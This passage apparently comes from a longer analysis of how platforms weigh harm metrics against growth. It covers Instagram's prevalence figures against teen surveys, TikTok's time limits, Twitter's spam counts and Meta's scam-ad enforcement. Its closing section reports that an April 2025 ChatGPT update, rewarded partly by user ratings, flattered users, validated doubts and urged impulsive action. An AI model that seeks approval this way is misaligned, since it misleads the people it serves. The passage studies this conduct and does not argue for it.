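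Decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so European users might see less of the change. Elsewhere, the main safeguard Meta described was auditing automated decisions on projects that no human had assessed. How much that helps depends on how many decisions Meta audits and whether it audits them before launch. If ten of these decisions overlooked a serious risk and auditors checked a random 5% of the total, they would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

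## Choosing which harm number to report: Instagram, TikTok and Twitter

Several times a year, Meta publishes the prevalence of harmful content on Instagram, which is the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. These figures are tiny, but when its staff asked Instagram users in 2021 what had happened to them on the app in the past week, the results were far worse. Both sets of figures may be accurate because they measure different things, but Meta chose to publish only the first.

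### Two ways to count harm on Instagram

Meta estimates prevalence by sampling content views and having reviewers judge whether the content broke a rule. In its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% of views on Instagram, or 2 in every 10,000.

The unpublished figures came from Bad Emotional Experience Feedback (BEEF), a survey that Arturo Béjar's team created. Béjar became known for his efforts against cyberbullying while working at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, and he returned as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021, according to Fortune (2026). The survey asked roughly 238,000 users about the previous seven days, according to The Record.

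Among users under 16, 26% recalled a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts. Court records later showed that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nude images, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

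| Measure | What it asks | Denominator | Result, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prevalence | Does this view show content that breaks the hate speech rule? | Content views on Instagram | 0.02% |
| BEEF survey | Did hostility over race, religion or identity give you a bad experience this week? | Surveyed users under 16 | 26% |
| BEEF survey | Did you receive unwanted sexual advances this week? | Surveyed users under 16 | 13% |
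| BEEF survey | Did you see nude images you didn't want to see? | Surveyed users aged 13 to 15 | 19% |

Béjar included the result on sexual advances in a 2021 memo to Facebook's executives, and Senator Josh Hawley raised the memo with him at a 2023 hearing, according to *Hawley Questions Facebook Whistleblower on Big Tech's Rampant Child Exploitation Problems*, published by Hawley's office. Béjar testified there that Meta defined harm too narrowly and "was grading its own homework".

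### How 0.02% and 26% can both be right

A teenager looks at many posts in a week, so a small risk per post adds up. If hate speech turns up at random, the chance of seeing at least one such post in n views is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the prevalence. With p at 0.0002 and n at 1,500, or about 215 posts a day, the chance is 26%. On those assumptions, Meta's published figure and the survey result could describe exactly the same posts.

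Prevalence alone doesn't show how many people a harm reaches, because exposure is uneven. Some teenagers follow accounts that attract a lot of hate speech, and others see none. If everyone who saw any saw five such posts in the week, the same prevalence would mean that only about 6% of teenagers saw any. The rest of the 26% would have to come from something else, such as comments that hurt without breaking a rule.

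The denominator causes a second problem. Suppose Instagram gets the same teenager to view 3,000 posts a week, with the same share of hate speech. Prevalence stays at 0.02%, but the chance of seeing hate speech rises to 45%. If all the additional posts are harmless, prevalence falls to 0.01%, even though the teenager sees as much hate speech as before. A team that increases engagement can therefore improve the published harm figure without preventing any harm.

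Prevalence captures few sexual advances. It is based on views of posts, and many advances arrive as private messages. A stranger who repeatedly asks a 14-year-old to chat also may not break any rule until much later, though the teenager can still say that the contact was unwanted.

### Is the survey any better?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that Meta generally doesn't share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the figure on nude images came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of the posts.

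Mosseri has a point, because people misremember when things happened and may blame Instagram for something they saw on another app. Those who have had a bad week may also be keener to answer. If teenagers who had received sexual advances were twice as likely to answer as the others, the true rate would be about 7% a week rather than 13%, which would still give a safety team plenty to worry about. For the true rate to be 1%, they would have to be about 15 times as likely to answer.

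Meta has also relied on surveys when they suited it. Its "bad for the world" test on Facebook's feed started with users' opinions of posts.

The survey's big practical advantage is that it measures common harms. Detecting a change in the stalking risk of 1 in 100,000 from the earlier example needed millions of users in each group of an A/B test. With 10,000 teenagers in each group, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unwanted advances from 13% to about 11.7%. Instagram could therefore ask this question when testing most changes to how strangers reach teenagers, and chance variation is not a good reason to leave the answer out of a launch review.

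Prevalence is also useful because it shows whether Meta's moderators and software are keeping rule-breaking posts away from users, and reviewers can apply the same standard every quarter. In 2022 the accounting firm EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly. But EY tested the figures against Meta's own criteria, so its conclusion doesn't show that prevalence was the right thing to measure.

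Facebook began publishing prevalence in 2018, three years before this survey, so it can't have picked the measure to hide these particular results. But it did decide to keep publishing prevalence without the survey results. State attorneys general alleged in their case against Meta that the low prevalence figures misled the public, given what the company knew from its survey.

Béjar proposed making Zuckerberg disclose survey data about bad experiences on every earnings call, according to ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*. That would give the figure the same audience as revenue. As Campbell's law predicts, it would also give Meta a strong reason to reword the question, or to survey teenagers only when the results were likely to look good. The proposal would work much better if someone outside Meta ran the survey.

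### The decision on private accounts

A fairly simple way for Instagram to reduce unwanted contact was to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers would need permission to see their posts. The fullest public account of why Instagram waited to do this is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The brief draws on internal documents, but the plaintiffs chose the passages.

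According to TIME's November 2025 report on the brief, Meta's researchers recommended the private default in 2019, and the company asked its growth team to study the effect. By 2020 that team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year with this default. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, also takes this figure from the brief. The Western Journal quotes an unnamed employee's warning of "a potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth".

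Legal Reader reports that Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended the safer default, but none of them could require it, and Meta put the change on hold.

Meta had an estimate of the harm in this case, so a lack of measurement doesn't explain why growth won. According to the brief, the company knew that the private default would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. That comes to nearly 2 billion a year, or about 1,300 for each teenager the growth team expected to lose. If both estimates are right, a company that rejects the default values keeping one monthly user more than preventing 1,300 unwanted interactions. In the earlier formula, growth minus λ times harm, this implies a very small λ. Some of those interactions were probably no worse than an unwelcome follow request, which makes the ratio less shocking, but the brief's total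 doesn't separate them from sexual approaches.

The growth team's figure is also somewhat suspect, because it was a forecast by people whose own metric stood to fall. Meta eventually made the change, so it now has the data to check the forecast by comparing teenagers' use before and after.

Tech Oversight calls the forecast the "underlying reason" for leaving minors unprotected, which is an inference. Meta rejects the broader allegations. According to KOAA, a Meta spokesperson said they rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that the full record would show that the company had listened to parents and made real changes.

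The brief's critics and defenders also disagree about when the policy changed. Legal Reader says that Instagram adopted the recommendation only in 2024. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) points out that in 2021 the company announced private accounts by default for new users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some other countries. Meta only encouraged teenagers already on Instagram to switch, which left most of them out of the change. A 13-year-old who had joined with a public account just before the change could therefore keep it public until 2024, when Meta introduced Teen Accounts with built-in limits on who could contact teenagers.

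TikTok, Instagram's main competitor for teenagers, acted before Instagram in January 2021, when it made all accounts of users aged 13 to 15 private by default, including existing ones. For this setting, that weakens a possible commercial defence, which is that strict settings may leave teenagers no safer if they drive them to a less careful competitor.

### What the 2026 trials decided

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, found that the company had willfully broken state consumer law by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram, and imposed $375 million in penalties (Fortune, 2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record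 of protecting teenagers.

The other jury, in Los Angeles, heard the case of one woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. It awarded her $6 million for depression and anxiety, and ordered Meta to pay 70% and YouTube's owner, Google, to pay the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Jurors voted ten to two in her favour on every question about negligence and failure to warn, Good Morning America reports. The New Mexico verdict is more directly relevant to the choice of harm numbers because it concerned what Meta had kept from the public.

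The largest case, in federal court in Oakland, never reached a verdict. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing features that harmed young users and misleading the public about it. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to decide the deception claims without a trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the two sides disputed the facts and that a jury could reasonably side with the states, but she did not find that Meta had lied.

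In her order, the judge quotes an employee who worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". She also cites Zuckerberg's deposition, in which he agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users. Meta argued that its public denials of addictiveness could not be false, because the standard diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction. The judge replied that an ordinary person could take the denials to mean that Meta had not designed its apps to cause compulsive use.

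One internal finding in the order gives some support to the idea that growth and safety can go together. A 2023 Instagram presentation reported that 56% of surveyed teenagers found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. A growth team planning years ahead would want to prevent those deletions, but an experiment lasting a few weeks would record the additional sessions and miss most of the deletions.

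The trial began on August 18. On the stand, Mosseri admitted that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing how few people had used them in early tests, SBS reports. One of the tools had attracted fewer than 1% of users. The number that matters is how many teenagers a tool protects, and announcing the tool shows only that the company built it.

Meta settled with the states after eight days. It also settled with a teenager during a separate trial that October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Neither settlement established whether the allegations were true.

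### What the settlement requires Meta to measure

The $17 billion settlement with Meta is in force. The California Attorney General's office announced it on August 26 as a proposal that needed court approval (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026), which cites the court's docket.

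Meta guaranteed $12 billion of the headline figure, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. It owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. Some reports give a total of about $18 billion because they add a separate agreement with Texas worth over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Spread evenly over the ten-year payment period, the guaranteed sum would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion.

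The product rules may matter more than the money because several of them limit engagement directly. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also block notifications to them during school hours and hide their like counts. These rules apply whether or not anyone proves harm in an experiment. If an Instagram team finds a way to keep teenagers scrolling for a third hour, the default limit will still stop most of them.

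The rules on measurement are weaker. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems and raw data and can report concerns directly to the states. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, welcomed the outside check but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be unlikely to see data such as how often Instagram puts children in contact with dangerous adults.

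Under the settlement, teenagers will also get a better way to report harmful content, and Meta must respond to 90% of their reports within six hours. This should help teenagers who have been waiting days for an answer. But the target measures speed, so a company could meet it by quickly rejecting every report. It also leaves out everyone who never reports anything. California's summary of the terms contains no target for reducing the share of teenagers who receive sexual advances or see unwanted nude images.

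Béjar, who had testified at the trial, wanted such a target. He called for "effectiveness obligations" and said that the level of harm must be independently measured and "cannot be what Meta says it is". The auditor could come close to this by asking the 2021 questions again of a random sample of teenage users drawn from Meta's records. With a large enough sample, the states could see within a year whether the new rules had changed the level of harm.

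### TikTok's screen-time tool

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to continue past it. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in October 2024 and described in the complaint how TikTok had judged the tool. The state had redacted those passages badly, and NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published their contents.

According to the complaint, teenagers in TikTok's experiments spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app without the time-limit tool and 107 with it. That 1.4% reduction left the average teenager 47 minutes over the limit. The state alleged that TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent.

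By that standard, the tool could succeed without changing how anyone spent the evening. The experiment had measured the right outcome and produced a clear answer. The alleged capture occurred in choosing which result would count as success.

An average can hide larger effects on a few people, and some teenagers may have found the reminder useful even if they kept watching. TikTok said that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. It cited default time limits, parental controls and private accounts for under-16s as safeguards it had introduced voluntarily. In that reply, TikTok defended having a time limit but didn't dispute the figure of 1.5 minutes.

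### Twitter's count of users it could show ads to

Twitter used the same number to track growth and as the base for reporting a risk, the share of accounts that were false or spam. From 2019 the company reported "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU), which counted accounts that logged in on a given day through a site or app that could show them advertisements. Twitter left out the accounts it had identified as fake or spam, and told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of those that remained.

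Readers could easily take this to mean that fewer than 5% of Twitter's accounts were fake. Suppose 260 million accounts are active on a given day, and Twitter identifies 20 million of them as fake, excludes them and reports 240 million. If another 12 million fakes remain undetected, they are 5% of the reported count, but the 32 million fakes together are more than 12% of the 260 million accounts that users might run into.

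Peiter Zatko was Twitter's head of security from late 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July, he alleged in a disclosure to US regulators that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million tied to growth in monetizable daily active users (mDAU), and had little personal incentive to measure how many spam accounts were on the whole platform. He wrote that when he asked the manager responsible how many there were, the manager said the company didn't really know.

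If mDAU grows from 230 million to 240 million in a year, finding another 5 million fakes among them cuts the growth in half, which gives Twitter an incentive not to look for them. But Twitter also had a commercial reason to keep bots out of the count it showed advertisers, as Zatko's disclosure acknowledged, because advertisers get poor results from accounts that never buy anything. His complaint applied most strongly to the accounts outside mDAU, which earned Twitter nothing and did not affect the bonus, but whose spam and scams real people still had to deal with.

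Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, told staff that Zatko's account was "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", and the company said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership. Agrawal had earlier explained that every quarter several people reviewed thousands of accounts, which Twitter picked at random from those it counted as mDAU. A random sample is a sound way to estimate how many fakes remain in that group, and a bonus wouldn't bias the estimate unless the reviewers became lenient. The sample can't be used to estimate how many fakes were among the accounts Twitter had already excluded.

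No court ruled on whether the bonuses had discouraged Twitter from looking for fakes. Elon Musk cited Zatko's disclosure when he tried to abandon his purchase of the company, but completed the deal in October 2022 before the case went to trial.

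## Meta's scam advertisements: a limit on what enforcement may cost

Scam ads earn a social platform money directly because fraudsters pay to run them, while harmful posts do so only by keeping people around to see ordinary ads. Blocking scam ads therefore tends to reduce both the harm and Meta's own growth metric, revenue. Because the loss can be measured in revenue, a Meta manager was able in early 2025 to put a figure on how much the company would give up to prevent fraud.

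The figure comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on in late 2025. Jeff Horwitz wrote the stories, one of them with Engen Tham, and the Pulitzer Prizes website carries the text. In late 2024 Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. They also projected that all ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, would bring in 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

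Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had since arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. The first estimate could well be too high, but even the $7 billion, which covers only the more obvious scams, is over 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

Meta's rules could also make an estimate too low. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies.

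### A ban at 95% certainty

To place an ad on Facebook or Instagram, an advertiser has to win an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters found that Meta bans the advertiser only if it is at least 95%. Below that, a likely scammer can keep advertising but has to pay more, through what Meta calls a "penalty bid".

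A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans. Say a mistaken ban does damage L, and leaving a fraudster in business does damage H. If the probability of fraud is p, a ban is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when p is greater than

L / (L + H).

This equals 0.95 only when L is 19 times H. Meta's threshold is therefore right only if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. That is hard to defend for investment scams, which can take a victim's savings, though it might be reasonable for a shop that exaggerates its discounts. If the scores are accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and all 1,000 can keep advertising.

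The formula also assumes that Meta can only ban an advertiser or leave it alone. Meta could instead require any advertiser with a score above, say, 50% to prove its identity before its next ad runs. Most honest businesses would lose a little time, and many fraudsters would have to give up or buy a stolen identity.

Meta was lenient even with advertisers it had caught. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and it left some "High Value Accounts" open after more than 500 strikes.

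### How a penalty bid works

Reuters doesn't give the formula for the penalty, but a simple auction shows its effect. Suppose the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder, and Meta counts only 70% of a suspected scammer's bid. An honest shop bids $6 and a suspect bids $10. Without the penalty, the suspect wins and pays $6. With the penalty, the $10 bid counts as $7 and still wins, but the suspect pays about $8.57, because 70% of that is $6. If the suspect bids only $8, the bid counts as $5.60, so the shop wins and pays $5.60.

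The penalty thus removes some scam ads and raises Meta's income from the others. Stone said the penalty's purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after it began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, Meta didn't profit from the policy, which weakens the suspicion that it adopted the policy to make money.

But raising prices is a poor way to keep out fraud. Scammers who take the most from each victim can best afford to bid more, so a surcharge will drive out sellers of shoddy phone cases before it drives out fake investment advisers. The Chinese company Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers even though more than half of its ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging it more for ads. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but did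 not say when.

### What $135 million can remove

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. In a November 2024 document, staff estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure.

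If each dollar of blocked advertising counted as a dollar lost, the team could remove at most

$135 million / $3,500 million = 3.9%

of those ads before reaching the limit. In practice it would remove less, because the allowance also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

That calculation may overstate what Meta loses by removing an ad, because the next bidder takes the space. If a scammer would have paid $6 and the replacement pays $4.80, Meta loses only $1.20. If replacements recovered 80% of the income on average and Meta counted only the net loss, the $135 million limit would let it remove $675 million of scam ads. That is about 19% of the higher-risk total, so most of those ads would still run.

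Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some of the other documents support this. After presenting a plan to Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives set out to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut, 2.8% of revenue, is almost 19 times the limit, so they must have expected either that other ads would replace most of the income or that other teams would make much of the cut. In early 2025 Meta also removed four fraudulent campaigns that together brought in $67 million a month. Without replacement ads, two months of that lost revenue would have nearly reached the limit.

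However, the manager in charge told staff, "Let's be cautious" and "We have specific revenue guardrails." These guardrails limited how much revenue a safety project could cost the company, though a guardrail metric can also be used to protect users from a growth project. Even a soft limit affects which cases a team brings forward, particularly when its own manager cites it.

Like the MSI rule for Facebook's feed, a fixed allowance does not vary with how much harm a further loss of revenue would prevent. If the team used up its $135 million by April and then discovered a ring that was emptying pensioners' accounts, it would have to ask for an exception or wait until July.

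Meta's staff compared scam revenue with the fines it might bring. They expected penalties of up to $1 billion, and in the November 2024 document they wrote that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. According to the same document, the company's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

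### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned over $18 billion from these companies in 2024. Its staff calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, which cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Late that year the team was asked to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to an internal document. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. On 2024 revenue, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3 billion a year.

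Without a control group, this can't show exactly how much the team achieved. But a number that falls when a team starts work and rises again after it stops is better evidence than a fall alone, since an unrelated trend would have to reverse at the right moment. The main difficulty is that Meta changed other things at the same time. It lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies, which brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

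The share could also have risen because honest Chinese companies advertised less. The retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta didn't consider part of the problem, together spent $17 million a day in mid-2024, about a third of Meta's China revenue. But even if both had stopped advertising while the banned ads stayed the same, the share would have risen from 9% to about 14%, which is still below 16%.

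Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China, and that the teams doubled their target for reducing fraud. A temporary team makes sense for a sudden problem if the company keeps what worked. But in February 2025 managers gave up the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta did this to concentrate on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

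Documents from May 2025 describe a spike in violations during which staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts belonging to Meta's official agency partners. These accounts had special protection, so when software flagged one of their ads, Meta kept showing it until a person had reviewed it, which could take days. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

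The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month from banned ads, about 0.02% of Meta's monthly revenue. Human reviewers had already found that these accounts ran banned ads almost exclusively. Before closing them, safety staff still wanted to confirm that colleagues who worked on ad growth wouldn't object. Meta told Reuters that the numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts, so the growth staff evidently didn't block everything. But a safety team that asks for permission over such a small sum has no real power to act alone.

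Meta tried to change the agencies' incentives. It had been paying them a commission of roughly 10%, and in early 2025 it began paying less to those that brought in too many bad ads. That follows the economists' advice to reward both tasks, but an agency could still profit if it earned more from fraudsters than it lost in commission. Rob Leathern, who once ran Facebook's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a platform could drop partners whose violation rates stayed above a threshold.

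### The price of checking every advertiser

A banned advertiser can often return with a new email address, because Meta requires little more than a name and a birthdate to open an account. Regulators have therefore asked platforms to verify every advertiser's identity. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which draws on the same documents, Meta estimated that introducing verification would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Staff thought they could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks.

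Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Taiwan began requiring it in 2024 and said it would fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company rushed to comply.

It's hard to say how well verification worked. In Meta's tests in places that required it, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but over a longer period in which it also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for public complaints. When Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in other countries, and staff noted that the revenue and the harm moved there too.

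A test in one country is therefore a misleading guide to a worldwide rule. Verification looks cheap because Meta recovers much of the lost revenue elsewhere, and its benefit looks larger than it is because the local figures leave out victims in other countries. If Meta verified everyone, fraudsters couldn't move to an unverified market on its platforms, so Meta would lose more revenue and probably prevent more fraud.

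Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other, higher-impact tools. The 29% result partly supports him, as does scammers' ability to produce fake documents with AI. He also said that verified advertisers accounted for 70% of Meta's revenue, up from 55% in 2024. In late 2024, Meta's policy staff had planned to announce a goal of verifying every advertiser, but Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

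### Cleaning the searches that regulators ran

In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify advertisers. Japanese officials had been judging the company by its Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms that anyone can search by keyword. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. According to Interaksyon, they wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and described their target as the "prevalence perception" of scams.

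Prevalence perception is how common scams appear to an outsider who searches the library. It can move very differently from the real figure. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in Japan and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the number of scams falls by 10%, but the searches now find none, so a regulator who trusts them will conclude that the problem is over.

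The real searches came close to that result. Staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in the last week of the effort and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't require verification. Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries and used the method in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere.

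Stone said this wasn't misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms, not just from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Each deletion did protect users, but a drop in scam ads in the library searches reflects a drop on the platform only if those searches remain a fair sample of all ads. Staff had picked out those searches for special treatment, which is the kind of corruption Campbell's law predicts.

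Meta also changed the library so that every new search triggered another check of the ads it returned. This catches more scams, but searching for fraud then removes some of the evidence. Regulators could get a better measure by having their own reviewers judge a random sample of all the ads Meta showed in their country, drawn in proportion to views, because Meta couldn't prepare for that sample without cleaning up the whole platform.

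### Whether fewer reports mean fewer scams

Meta's main evidence of progress is a drop in user reports of scam ads, which Stone told Reuters in November 2025 had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months. That would be a large improvement if users remained as likely to report a scam ad when they saw one.

The number of reports depends on how many scam ads people see, how many they recognize and how often they report them. If scam views fell by 30% and the share that users reported fell by 40%, reports would drop by 58%, because 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42. Users had some reason to stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that people filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Its next goal was to dismiss no more than 75%. Those reports concerned messages, but someone who gets no answer about a fraudulent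 message may not report a fraudulent ad either. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* also gives this as a reason to doubt how much a fall in reports is worth celebrating.

Meta's internal target was to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3%, a 28% reduction and about half the percentage fall in reports. The two measures cover different things, and Meta may have done better than it planned. But the company could measure the revenue share and chose to publish the change in reports.

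The number of ads Meta removes is even harder to interpret. Stone said in November 2025 that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year, and Platformer points out that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024. Google may have stricter enforcement, more scams or a different way of counting. Figures on the prevalence of scams would help to show which, but no platform publishes them.

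Losses are a better check because Meta doesn't produce the figures. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. If reports of scam ads have halved because there are half as many scams, losses that begin with ads on Meta's platforms should eventually fall too.

### Lawsuits and rulings in 2026

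In May 2026 Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, sued Meta over scam ads, citing the leaked documents. The county alleges that Meta's public assurances about fighting fraud were part of the misconduct (The Star, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*, 2026). On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. In its complaint, the state objects to the penalty pricing and to Meta's opposition to verification, and asks the court to appoint a monitor (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

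Rhode Island also used the Ad Library as evidence, citing an ad that appeared there in more than 2,000 versions and promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days. Searches of the library can still prove that scams exist, even though finding none proves little.

Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded". Stone said that in the past year the company had removed more than 159 million scam ads, expanded advertiser verification and introduced warnings about suspicious friend requests (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

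Private plaintiffs have mostly been losing. In June a federal judge threw out a lawsuit over fraudsters' property ads on Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another federal judge dismissed investors' claims that Meta's AI tools had enabled fraudulent schemes, and two similar cases involving nearly $30 million in losses failed soon afterwards, at least for now (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). Federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, so those rulings did not decide whether Meta tolerated the fraud. Financial advisers whom scammers impersonated have also sued, and Meta is relying on Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what others post (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026).

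The government cases could do more to change Meta's calculation, because Rhode Island wants a penalty for each violation as well as the profits from the ads. Taiwan's fine for each ad led Meta to verify advertisers, though the prospect of $1 billion in total fines had not. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. That case wasn't about scam ads, but the award was 25 times the most that Meta's staff had expected the company to pay in fines for them.

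## A ChatGPT update that users liked and expert testers doubted

In most of the Meta cases, staff had quantified the harm before executives weighed it against growth. The testers who doubted an April 2025 update to ChatGPT felt only that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of why it released the update.

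The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to seek users' approval by flattering them and agreeing with them when it should correct them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also had more serious effects, validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

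### User ratings as a reward

OpenAI starts with a model it has already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on good sample answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the training system scores the answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

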